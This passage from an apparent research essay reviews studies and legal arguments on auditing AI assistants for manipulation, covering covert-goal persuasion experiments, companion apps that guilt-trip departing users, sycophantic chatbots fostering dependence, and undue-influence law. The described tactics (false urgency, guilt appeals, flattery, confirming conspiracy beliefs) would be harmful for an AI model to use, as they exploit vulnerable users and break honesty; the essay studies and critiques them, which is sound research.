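Researchers cannot ethically talk participants into a bad investment to see whether a tactic works, so they use lower or imaginary stakes and explain the deception afterwards. Sabour and colleagues also excluded people who reported physical or mental health conditions, and at the end told all participants the best choice in each scenario.

These precautions are necessary, but they exclude many of the people regulators worry about most, which could make an assistant look safer than it is. Even among the remaining participants, those with lower self-esteem were somewhat more likely to make harmful financial choices. This evidence is weak because self-esteem was one of many traits the researchers examined, but it suggests that results from a screened sample may not apply to everyone.

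For a product already in use, a company could remove a suspect tactic for a random half of its customers and see whether fewer of them buy the fund. This would measure the tactic's effect on the choices of real customers, including vulnerable ones, without exposing anyone to a new risk. The other half would still be exposed for a while, so the company should keep the experiment short and stop early if the harm becomes clear. If the tactic is plainly a lie, the company should remove it for everyone.

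Effects that build up slowly are harder to measure. The one-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues shows how long the effect of a short conversation lasts, but not what a month of conversations does. To study dependence on a companion app, researchers would have to assign people to weeks of use, or to none, and survey them repeatedly. Some would drop out, and if those who felt worst left first, the results would make the app look better than it is.

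Simulated users avoid most of these problems, because nobody gets hurt and a computer can run thousands of conversations overnight. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) uses them in its manipulation test, a game called MakeMeSay that OpenAI developed. One model has 15 turns to get another to say a secret codeword. The first model must not say the word before the other does, and it loses if the other model guesses the word. Grok 4.20 won 8 percent of its games against a version of the older Grok 3 Mini, compared with 13 percent for Grok 4. Because Grok 4.20 did badly on such a simple test, xAI concluded that it did not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

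That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Tricking a small language model into saying a word is very different from persuading a lonely person to move her savings, so a model could be bad at one and good at the other. An auditor would need to check that simulated users respond to the same conversations as real people do before using them to estimate effects.

### Which developers publish results?

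Google DeepMind tests its models' manipulative abilities on people and publishes some of the results. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment, approved by an ethics committee of outside academics, that compared 421 people who talked to a chatbot with 189 who read flashcards of common arguments about the same topic. The chatbot had instructions to persuade people and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The researchers measured changes in opinion and whether people were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

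Gemini 3 Pro had a larger effect than the flashcards on most measures, but did not differ significantly from the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two models were equally persuasive. Even with 421 people per model, such a study would have only about a one in ten chance of detecting a difference between 20 and 22 percent.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives 3.6 as the largest odds ratio for belief change, for both the older and the newer model. If 20 percent of the people who read flashcards had changed their minds, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47 percent did so after talking to the chatbot. This large effect combines the influence of having a conversation, hearing only one side and facing manipulative techniques. The published comparison doesn't show how much each contributed, because it has no group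 that talked to an honest chatbot.

Google compares these results with an *alert threshold*, a warning level below the point at which it thinks a model could cause severe harm by manipulating people. Both models were below it, but the manipulation section of the Gemini 3 Pro report does not give the threshold's value. Outsiders therefore know that Google accepted 3.6, but not whether it would have accepted 4 or 40. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, an essay about the persuasion tests in OpenAI's GPT-4o system card, argues that readers should be able to trace how a developer got from a task to a result and from the result to a threshold. Google's readers can trace only the step from task to result.

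In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) again reported that the model had some ability to influence people's beliefs and behaviour, but below the alert threshold. This time it gave no odds ratio, and it warned that tests may not reveal everything a model can do. Google has since released more models, including Gemini 4 Argon, whose card is dated October on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page.

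In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks from its models. It said it would instead deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures mostly govern what models write and how customers use them, so they do not require OpenAI to measure effects on people. But that year OpenAI also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which commits it to assessing harmful manipulation in its most advanced models.

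## Do the tactics in a transcript predict the effect on the person?

Google DeepMind published odds ratios for Gemini 3 Pro that showed the model could change people's minds, but not whether its manipulative tactics contributed to the change. This matters to auditors because counting tactics takes far fewer resources than measuring effects. An LLM judge can label thousands of simulated conversations before a product has any customers, whereas an experiment needs hundreds of volunteers. If tactics reliably predicted effects, auditors could often count tactics instead of running an experiment.

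In March 2026, Google's researchers published *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a fuller account of the Gemini experiments. They concluded that how often a model uses manipulative tactics does not consistently predict how well it changes minds.

### More tactics, similar results

The researchers ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Each participant gave a rating from 0 to 100, such as their support for a policy, before and after learning more about the subject. About a third of them learned from static cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, such as getting the person to put more money into a riskier fund.

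Roughly half of the people who talked to Gemini got a version instructed to pursue its goal using particular manipulative tactics. The rest got a version that was given the goal but no tactics, and was instructed not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

Participants could then act on their views. In the policy studies, they could agree to sign a petition or donate part of their bonus (£3 in Britain) to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they could ask to see an adviser or stake an extra £1 on the investment strategy they had just chosen. In the health studies, they could ask to see a health adviser or trade some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers told participants this afterwards.

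An LLM judge searched the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, blaming or maligning an out-group, making people doubt the sources around them, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. It found at least one of these in 30.3 percent of replies from the version instructed to use them and in 8.8 percent of replies from the version given only a goal. In extra conversations with simulated users, the rates were 64.5 and 22.3 percent, so an auditor who relied on simulated users could greatly overestimate how often real customers encounter these tactics.

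The table below, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how many participants changed their beliefs or acted. "Strengthened" covers people who started neutral or on the favoured side and moved at least halfway from there to the end of the scale. "Changed sides" covers people who started on the other side and crossed the midpoint. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between the two versions of the chatbot.

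| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Covert goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| **Policy:** changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| **Policy:** agreed to sign petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| **Policy:** donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Finance:** strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49%* |
| **Finance:** changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| **Finance:** asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
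| **Finance:** staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| **Health:** strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59%* |
| **Health:** changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| **Health:** asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| **Health:** took trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Only three of the twelve outcomes differed significantly between the two versions, one in finance and two in health. In all three, the version instructed to use tactics had the larger effect. None of the four policy outcomes differed significantly, although that version used tactics more than three times as often in the policy conversations.

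Oddly, in the health studies, the chatbot with only a goal strengthened people's preferences less than the cards did. The researchers suggest that safety training on health topics may have made the model dull. Participants found it more repetitive in these studies than in the others, and they rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 when it had only a goal and 3.3 when it also had the tactics. The tactic instructions may therefore have helped partly by making the conversation livelier. The cards were also unusually persuasive in these studies, perhaps because they quoted supposed reviews from a focus group.

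There is reason to be careful with the paper's conclusion. All three significant differences come from finance or health, where nobody knows how much more often the model used tactics. The researchers did not count tactics in those subjects because they had checked their LLM judge only on policy conversations.

The other reason is that the study could easily have missed small differences. To detect a gap between 46 and 49 percent, it would have needed about 4,300 people in each group, and it had just over 500. In all twelve rows, the unrounded figure is higher with the tactic instructions than without them. The rows are not independent, because the same people supplied several of the outcomes, but we would not expect this pattern if the instructions made no difference. The study is good evidence that tripling the rate of tactics does not come close to tripling the effect, but it does little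 to show that the extra tactics add nothing.

### Which tactics went with a change of mind?

The researchers also looked for correlations between individual tactics and outcomes. Participants were less likely to change their belief as Gemini intended when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned an out-group or encouraged doubt about other sources. No tactic correlated significantly with what participants did afterwards, such as donating.

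These correlations are exploratory, and the researchers did not adjust them for the number of tests. Even if no real associations existed, 20 tests would produce about one "significant" result by chance, on average. An auditor should not conclude from these correlations that appeals to guilt are harmless.

The labels are also unreliable in the cases that matter most. The judge was correct about 95 percent of the time on clear examples. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched humans' yes-or-no labels only 57 percent of the time, not much better than a coin toss.

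They also asked experts to label a few of the hard cases. The experts' agreement with the judge was 0.15 on a chance-corrected score similar to kappa, and their agreement with ordinary raters was slightly below zero. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge applies a more stable standard for manipulation than untrained people do. But 0.15 is very low, and the simpler reading is that nobody agreed much about these cases.

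### Can other detectors do better?

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested several existing detectors against changes in real people's beliefs. Its dataset, PUPPET, contains 1,035 conversations, each between GPT-4o and a different British or American adult. Participants chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Those who chose the investing question rated the statement that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

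In two-thirds of the experimental conditions, GPT-4o had a hidden incentive and a choice of manipulative tactics. In half of these, the incentive was harmful, such as steering someone towards risky spending, and in the other half it was benign. In the remaining conditions, GPT-4o had instructions to be neutral and present both sides.

The researchers then had GPT-4o score every conversation using prompts from earlier research on detecting manipulation, including the MentalManip project on film dialogue and a system for analysing courtroom manipulation. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with the size of the belief shift (between −0.05 and 0.04). The ninth, a rating from 1 to 5 of how persuasive the conversation was overall, had a correlation of 0.137, so it accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in belief shift.

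This is a serious problem for using these detectors to predict effects, but the test was hard. The researchers measured the size of each shift regardless of its direction, so a person who moved 20 points away from GPT-4o's advice counted the same as one who moved 20 points towards it. The sample also included the neutral conversations. If an honest discussion of investing moves someone by 15 points, a perfect detector of manipulation should still give it a score of zero, which lowers the correlation between the detector's scores and belief shift.

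Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to read each conversation and predict the participant's final rating. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Giving the models the participant's age, personality scores and other personal details made little consistent difference.

This result can't be fairly compared with the detectors' results, which look much worse, because the models were predicting the direction of the shift as well as its size and knew the participant's starting rating. That rating is a strong clue by itself, because someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points but could fall a long way. We would need to know how well the starting rating alone predicts the shift to tell how much the models learned from the conversation.

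Their errors were also large. Participants moved by an average of 15.7 points in one direction or the other, so predicting no change for everyone would have given an average error of 15.7 points. GPT-4o, the best of the four, had an average error of 14.3 points. Without personal details, the other three had average errors between 15.6 and 16.6 points, about as good as predicting no change. An auditor could not use such predictions to decide whether a particular customer had been misled.

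Giving GPT-4o a harmful hidden incentive did roughly double the odds that a participant would move towards the harmful belief. The researchers assigned the incentives at random, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than any of the correlations.

### What happens when researchers change the tactics?

To find out whether a tactic causes an effect, researchers have to control who encounters it, as in the experiments reported in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*.

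The study began with goodbyes because they are easy to spot and come just when a company might want to keep someone talking. Between 12 and 23 percent of real conversations in three chatbot datasets included a goodbye, and the share rose above half in some of the longest ones. The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. In 1,200 conversations, GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and said goodbye. The apps replied with one of six manipulative tactics 37 percent of the time. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), while others hinted at something interesting, such as a selfie the companion had just taken.

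Experiments with 3,300 American adults tested these tactics in controlled chats. The manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The two main reasons were curiosity and anger at being pressured, not enjoyment.

Engagement here means time, messages and words, so a person who stays to type an angry reply counts as engaged. The figure of 14 times is the largest increase the researchers found, and it is relative to the small amount people usually write after saying goodbye. Still, these experiments show that a tactic in a transcript can directly change behaviour. In the final experiment, the same tactics also made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app. Needy or coercive replies produced the worst reactions.

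In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) kept the chatbot's tactics the same and varied whether the interface pointed them out. In the study, released in October, 488 Americans asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. About half used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, an interface that interrupted after the third reply to warn them that the chatbot could be manipulative, and tagged suspect replies from then on. Users could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might work on them and the hidden incentive behind it.

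People who used the ordinary chat window moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's objective, while those who used DISARM moved 3.3 points, or 78 percent less. DISARM users also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less and were less inclined to follow its advice.

The 12-point difference is large and participants were assigned to groups at random, so this is convincing evidence that the interface worked, at least for the length of one conversation. The percentage reduction is less certain, because participants chose from topics on which their initial belief and confidence were low, and low ratings tend to rise a little the second time even if nothing happens in between. If 3 points of the rise in each group came from this, the true reduction would be from 12.3 points to 0.3, or about 98 percent. Some DISARM users, having just been warned that the chatbot was manipulative, may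 also have been reluctant to report that it had swayed them, which would make the reduction look larger than it was.

DISARM disclosed both the chatbot's tactics and its hidden incentives, and Smith and colleagues did not test the two separately. The disclosure removed most of the original 15-point shift, but this does not establish that the tactics caused most of it. Disclosing the incentives could have reduced the shift by itself. A customer who learns that a salesman is on commission will be warier of everything he recommends, whether or not his flattery was working.

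DISARM had the chatbot choose its tactic and incentive before writing each reply, and took the tags from that plan, which an auditor would not have. An earlier attempt used a language model that read only the text, but it barely agreed with two human reviewers, with kappas between 0.01 and 0.11. The reviewers agreed only moderately with each other on 100 replies.

### How can all of these results be true?

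The experiments show that tactics can have large effects, but the correlations suggest that counting tactics reveals very little about those effects. Several explanations could reconcile these findings, and researchers have tested some much better than others.

The best-tested explanation is that a hidden goal can cause much of the harm without a list of tactics. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, an assistant given only a hidden goal, and free to use any tactic it knew, led about as many people to harmful choices as one also given a list of established tactics. The Google policy studies also support this explanation. An assistant with a goal can rely on true but selective statements, which leave a judge nothing to flag.

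The assistant with the list in that trial also tended to use pleasant methods. In the emotional scenarios, 46 percent of its replies tried to make the user feel good and 5 percent used a guilt trip. In the financial scenarios, urgency appeared in only 3 percent of replies and invented information in 4 percent. Flattery and charm are not among the eight tactics in the Google study, so a judge checking for those eight would have missed much of what this assistant did.

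Another explanation is that a tactic can work on one outcome and fail on another. Guilt kept people in the chat in the goodbye experiments, but it was associated with less belief change in the Google study. Both can be true because someone can stay to argue without changing their mind. The goodbye experiments tested part of this explanation directly and found that the same replies kept people talking but made them want to leave the app for good. In the policy and health parts of the Google study, Indian participants were less likely than British and American ones to strengthen their beliefs, but more likely to commit money or agree to take some other step.

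Unreliable labels must account for some of the weakness too. Random errors shrink a correlation roughly according to this formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the labels × reliability of the ratings)

Suppose the true correlation between tactics and belief shift is 0.30, and the reliabilities are 0.4 for the labels and 0.7 for the ratings, where 1 means no random error. The observed correlation would be about 0.16. If the true correlation were 0.80, the observed one would still be about 0.42, so errors of this size could make a modest link between tactics and effects hard to detect, but not a strong one. The studies show that reviewers disagree about tactics, but they do not estimate how much this disagreement lowers the observed correlation.

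The last explanation is that chatbots may save some tactics for people who are already resisting. Human salespeople do this, since there is no need to pressure a customer who has already reached for a wallet. It can make an effective tactic look counterproductive. Suppose an assistant like Ruth's talks to 200 savers about the fund, of whom half are open to the idea and half are resistant. It mostly tries guilt on the resistant ones:

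| | Bought after an appeal to guilt | Bought without one |
|---|---|---|
| **Open to the fund** | 12 of 20 (60%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| **Resistant** | 16 of 80 (20%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| **Everyone** | 28 of 100 (28%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

In this example, appealing to guilt raises the purchase rate by 10 percentage points among both kinds of saver. But an auditor comparing all the transcripts would find that people who received an appeal to guilt were less likely to buy, because most of them had been unwilling from the start.

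A similar effect could explain why fear and guilt had negative correlations with belief change in the Google study. But those tactics may also simply have annoyed people, as needy goodbyes did, and the correlations are consistent with both explanations. Selection could also work in the opposite direction. The chatbot in the DISARM study was instructed to back off when a user resisted, so the users it manipulated most would tend to be the most agreeable, and its tactics would look more effective than they were.

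None of these studies tested the resistance explanation, though Smith and colleagues found that DISARM users who went along with the chatbot moved further towards its objective, with a correlation of 0.28. They point out that the people who pushed back may have been harder to persuade in the first place, so the correlation doesn't show that pushing back reduced the chatbot's effect.

PUPPET may already contain the data for a better test. At each turn of a manipulative conversation, the researchers' program drew three tactics at random and offered them to GPT-4o, which could use one or none. The draw was independent of how the person was reacting, although GPT-4o's choice may have depended on it. Researchers could therefore compare people in conversations where the program offered guilt as a tactic early on with people in conversations where it did not, regardless of what GPT-4o then wrote.

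## Can a relationship with an AI system raise the suspicion that human relationships raise?

An auditor who labelled every tactic in Ruth's conversations and measured its effect on her might still not know why she listened to the assistant. English judges start with that question. If Ruth had given $40,000 to a neighbour she trusted, the presumption of undue influence would probably require the neighbour to show that she had decided freely.

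Paterson and Bant (2026), in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, point out that personalised AI services raise a similar concern about people's choices, but courts have generally applied the doctrine of undue influence to influence between humans. An AI system is not sentient, and it pursues purposes people have defined.

### Is Ruth's trust the right kind?

People can come to rely on a chatbot quickly. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. One study lasted three weeks, about as long as Ruth's conversations. By the end, users of a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions.

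A chatbot feels nothing for its users, but that need not matter in law, because a client can rely on a solicitor who doesn't care about her. Huntington, in *AI Companions and Family Law*, accepts that relationships with AI companions are not reciprocal, but treats them as relationships because users experience them that way.

A *fiduciary*, such as a trustee, is someone the law requires to put another person's interests first. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks (2026) argues that whether a company owes such duties to its chatbot's users depends on how it markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users actually rely on it. This test is narrower than one based on trust alone, which would be too broad because some people will trust any machine that answers politely.

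An earlier proposal to treat digital platforms as "information fiduciaries" never took hold in law. Marks argues that this is because platforms have no defined purpose, users do not really delegate anything to them, and users are not vulnerable through trust in the way fiduciary law requires. People may well ask an app sold as a financial adviser to look after their pension, which they would not ask of a photo-sharing app. Ruth's claim would be strong if the company had advertised the assistant as a money coach for retired people, but weak if she had put her questions to an email-writing tool and decided for herself that it could give good advice about funds.

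Marks would impose duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality that companies could not avoid through standard terms of service. The duty of loyalty goes further than the presumption of undue influence, because it would bar kickbacks altogether. If the fund paid the company for each new investor, Ruth would not have to show that the payment changed what the assistant wrote.

Huntington draws on family law, which already deals with attachment and the vulnerability that comes with it. Legislators and judges often intervene when an imbalance of power makes a family relationship harmful, and Huntington thinks they should also address the imbalance between technology companies and users of AI companions. Human therapists need a licence, but chatbots marketed for therapy have not had to pass similar checks. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, an article about Huntington's work, suggests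 that regulators ask whether users can detach from a companion, whether they know that its empathy is synthetic, and whether it has safeguards against emotional over-reliance. An auditor could start checking all three by examining the product, before anyone is harmed.

Judges do not presume undue influence between husbands and wives, because large gifts between them are not unusual. A company that sold virtual spouses might make the same argument if a user spent $5,000 on presents for one. The argument should fail, because the user would be paying a business, while married couples usually share the benefit of their money.

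### Who would be the influencer?

The assistant can't be the defendant, since it is not a legal person and has no money to give back. Huntington told Columbia University that the other party to the relationship is the company, however much it feels like the chatbot. Often several companies are involved, because a *developer* trains the model and a *deployer* offers it to customers, sometimes through a third company's servers. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous 2026 conference submission, warns that these layers of control make it less clear who is responsible.

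Marks puts the duties on the deployer, which placed the system in front of a vulnerable user. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) recommends a duty of loyalty for both developers and deployers of consumer agents, particularly in areas such as finance and health care.

If a fund company rents a model and instructs it to promote the fund, the company is responsible for that instruction. If it gave no such instruction, and the model invented deadlines because the developer's training had rewarded sales, the developer deserves more of the blame. But Ruth can't see the instructions or the training, so it is probably fairest to let her claim against the fund company, which chose the model and took her money, and let the two companies divide the cost.

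Some deployers have no obvious reason to want users to become dependent. Huntington reports that New York's Office for the Aging gives free AI companions to older people, after a pilot scheme with 900 devices. An auditor would still need to know whether the manufacturer earns more when people use the companions for longer.

### Can there be an abuse of trust without a mind?

A chatbot has no intentions in the way that people do, so a critic might object that it cannot abuse anyone's trust. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, reply that the law can already ascribe an intention to someone regardless of what they were thinking, or hold them to an objective standard, such as reasonable care.

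Ayres and Balkin propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, and that they require the people and companies behind it to take reasonable care. A company whose program does a fiduciary's work would owe the highest level of care, because replacing a human agent with an AI one should not reduce anyone's duty. Marks agrees with much of this but objects that it assumes an answer to the prior question of when fiduciary duties arise.

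Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that legal intent has never depended only on a person's mental state. In Lucy v. Zehmer, a 1954 Virginia case, a man claimed he was joking when he signed a contract to sell his farm. The court enforced the contract because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. For AI, Gervais and Nay would often use design goals as a substitute for intent. They regard the harm as "the successful execution of the design goal" when a company programs a chatbot to keep users talking and the chatbot does so by exploiting their emotional vulnerabilities.

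Gervais and Nay find some support in Garcia v. Character.AI, a lawsuit over a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after forming an intense relationship with a chatbot. The company described the chatbot as a neutral tool for users' own expression. Gervais and Nay read the court as focusing on whether design and deployment decisions had created an unreasonable risk, without treating the chatbot's lack of consciousness as decisive. The court ruled before any trial, so the ruling shows which arguments a court will hear but doesn't establish whether they will succeed.

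The design-goal approach works less well when the goal was innocent. A developer might train a model to earn high ratings from users and find that it has learned to flatter them. Nobody intended the flattery, but several years of research have made it foreseeable, so Ayres and Balkin's standard would cover it.

Undue influence law needs these repairs less than most areas of law. The Court of Appeal set aside Dennis Pritler's gift even though one of the judges was prepared to accept that Mrs Osborn had done nothing reprehensible. If judges can set aside a gift without finding wrongful intent, they can presumably do so without finding that the source of the influence has a mind.

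### Gifts, scale and useful advice

Undue influence law is mainly a way to undo transactions, so it is hard to apply to a chatbot, which receives no property from its users. This is less of an obstacle when the money goes to someone connected with the influencer. Under Etridge, for instance, a bank can lose its security because of a husband's undue influence if it has not taken the required steps. By analogy, Ruth might recover her money from a fund that had paid for the assistant's recommendation.

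If she bought the fund from an unconnected company on a general assistant's advice, the deployer would have nothing to return, and the seller would have no reason to suspect anything. Sometimes there is no transaction for a court to set aside. Tech Policy Press' *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection from Chatbot Harms* considers an AI companion that gradually reinforces one ideology until the user's politics become more intolerant.

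Scale creates another difficulty. A judge deciding whether Mrs Osborn had influence over Pritler could hear about their meals together, but a company with a million users cannot know each user in such detail. ZwillGen, a law firm, imagines one human adviser who nominally supervises 10,000 AI-managed clients and effectively cannot exercise judgement over any particular decision. But courts already presume that some categories of relationship involve influence, such as that between solicitor and client, and they could treat apps sold as financial advisers or therapists in the same way.

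Lindley justified the presumption on the ground that influence of this kind is impossible to prove. That reason also needs adjusting, because Ruth, unlike Miss Allcard, has a transcript. But the company holds the instructions, the commission agreement and the training records, so there is still a case for requiring it to explain itself.

The objection that liability would discourage useful advice is harder to answer. Ayres and Balkin argue that courts look for a guilty state of mind in some speech cases because people might otherwise censor themselves for fear of a lawsuit, and that a program has no such fear. But the company that owns the program can still fear lawsuits. If it had to justify every large decision its customers made, it might have the assistant refuse all questions about money, and people who cannot afford a human adviser would lose the most. Courts could reduce this risk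 by shifting the burden of proof only when the deployer or a business partner profits from the transaction. A company with no financial stake in a customer's investments could then let its assistant keep explaining fund fees.

### Reading a relationship from a transcript

A judge can hear witnesses describe a relationship, while an auditor may have only the conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such relationships in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic, so the team had access to data that outside auditors rarely get.

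The researchers were studying *disempowerment*, by which they meant that someone ends up with false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values. Because a person's true values are seldom clear from a transcript, they mainly measured the potential for each of these. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe.

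Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common kind, at 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. It included cases in which Claude confirmed a user's belief that they were the target of a conspiracy. Severe cases of the other two kinds each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 percent of those about software.

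The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors", which are not disempowering by themselves but might make it more likely. They closely resemble what courts consider in undue influence cases:

| Factor | What a severe case looks like | Nearest legal counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | The user submits completely to the chatbot's judgement | The influencer's apparent authority, in California |
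| **Attachment** | The user's sense of identity depends on the chatbot | The emotional bond behind many disputed gifts |
| **Reliance** | The user cannot get through the day without it | A relationship of trust and confidence |
| **Vulnerability** | The user is in an acute crisis | The giver's illness, distress or isolation |

About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability. The more severe any factor was, the more often conversations had the potential to disempower the user, and the more often they seemed to have done so. Authority and attachment were most strongly linked to signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user regretting having sent a message that Claude wrote.

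This fits the courts' view that trust and dependence are warning signs, but does not strongly confirm it. The same model rated the factors and the disempowerment from the same transcript, so a generally alarming conversation could have raised both ratings. People in a crisis may also bring riskier questions to a chatbot, whatever it writes back.

The ratings are fairly rough. More than 95 percent were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A judge that rated every conversation in ordinary traffic "mild" would do even better, because it would be off by more than one level only on the rare severe cases. The classifier for authority also flagged conversations in which the user made Claude call *them* "Master", the reverse of what the researchers were looking for.

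Privacy rules confined the study to single transcripts, which is its biggest limitation for a case like Ruth's. Her three weeks would have appeared as about twenty separate conversations, most of them perhaps no worse than mild. The transcripts also would not show whether she had stopped phoning her daughter. An audit like this can estimate how common signs of dependence are and compare products, but it would often miss a relationship that built up slowly.

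### What a satisfied user proves

User approval may be a weak defence of a product, though companies often rely on it. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average only where users seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted judgements that were not their own, and those conversations often included expressions of regret.

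These ratings cannot show that disempowerment caused the approval, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that can test for causation. In one, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who received endorsements were about 25 percent more convinced that they had been in the right and 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship than those who received disapproval. They also rated the replies about 9 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more inclined to use the chatbot again.

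Some of these people may have been in the right, in which case refusing to apologise did them no harm. But Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern in two experiments about imaginary conflicts where other people had already judged the user to be in the wrong. Participants often described the flattering chatbots as objective or fair. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from people's dislike of criticism.

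In a later experiment, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) gave one model four sets of instructions, including one for an ordinary chatbot as a comparison. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 82 percent of the time, the ordinary version 60 percent and the most sycophantic version 9 percent. People nevertheless found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's opinions or in the quality of emails people wrote with their help, but each study had only about 50 people per version and could have missed modest differences.

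The courts took a similar view of satisfaction long ago. Lindley described Miss Allcard's gifts as willing but still thought she had once had the right to undo them. If a relationship has shaped what someone wants, that influence may also have produced their satisfaction, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that they chose freely. It isn't evidence of manipulation either, because people are also satisfied with good advisers.

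The gift cases suggest that it is better to question customers after they have stopped relying on the assistant. Miss Allcard sued only after she had left the sisterhood, and Pritler's year of reflection did not count because he relied on Mrs Osborn throughout. An auditor could contact customers a month after they last used the assistant, have an independent adviser explain the fund's fees, and ask whether they would buy it again. If 90 of 100 customers were satisfied on the night but only 60 would buy again, the figure of 60 would be more informative, especially when compared with the same figure for customers of an honest assistant.

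### The cost of measuring vulnerability

An auditor would have to link Ruth's conversations to see her three weeks as one relationship, and would have to record that she is lonely, talks late at night and has $80,000 in savings. Huntington warns that companies can and do sell the intimate information that people give to AI companions. An audit file would gather the most useful parts of that information in one place.

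Sharma and colleagues avoided reading users' messages without permission by having a model sort descriptions of the conversations into groups and summarize each group. They noticed that the summaries did not always match the conversations. A human reviewer could have corrected the mistakes, but only by reading private conversations about subjects such as divorce or suicidal thoughts.

A score for each individual would be more dangerous than a summary. Suppose an auditor rates every customer's vulnerability from 0 to 100, and Ruth gets 85. A careful company would use the scores to stop promoting funds to people like her, but its sales team could use them to contact the most vulnerable customers first. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) notes that a companion's ability to adjust to a user's personality and tastes may already increase its influence. With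 vulnerability scores, it could also choose whom to press and when. Marks's duty of confidentiality would forbid a company to make money from the information without permission, but enforcing that duty would require someone to discover the violation.

The European directive also gives companies a reason not to check whether a customer is suffering a misfortune, because exploiting the misfortune counts only if the trader knows about it. A score of 85 in the company's own database would be good evidence that it knew. California's statute handles this better because it also matters whether the influencer *should* have known.

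An auditor can limit the danger by keeping individual scores from the company, reporting only totals and deleting the rest. The auditor can also examine the marketing, the design and the way the system presents itself without scoring customers or reading their conversations. Actual reliance is the only fact Marks would examine that requires information about users. Researchers can measure it in volunteers who agree to weeks of study, as Ibrahim and colleagues did. The loneliest customers may be the least likely to volunteer, so the results could still understate how much people like Ruth depend on the product.

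## Should an audit flag tactics, measure effects or do both?

Whoever decides whether an assistant like Ruth's passes an audit could base the decision on a review of its transcripts, an experiment that measures its effects, or both.

The case for counting tactics is largely practical. Counting takes few resources, auditors can do it before release, and it catches attempts that fail. Developers can also use a flag to find the message that needs fixing, which they can't do with an odds ratio of 1.7. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* adds the moral argument that manipulation interferes with people's ability to form their own beliefs, whether or not anything bad follows. The paper also suggests that tactic counts could be used to estimate a model's likely impact before release if researchers found a strong link between tactics and outcomes. Its own experiments found no consistent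 link, so for now a low count is weak evidence that a product has little effect on people.

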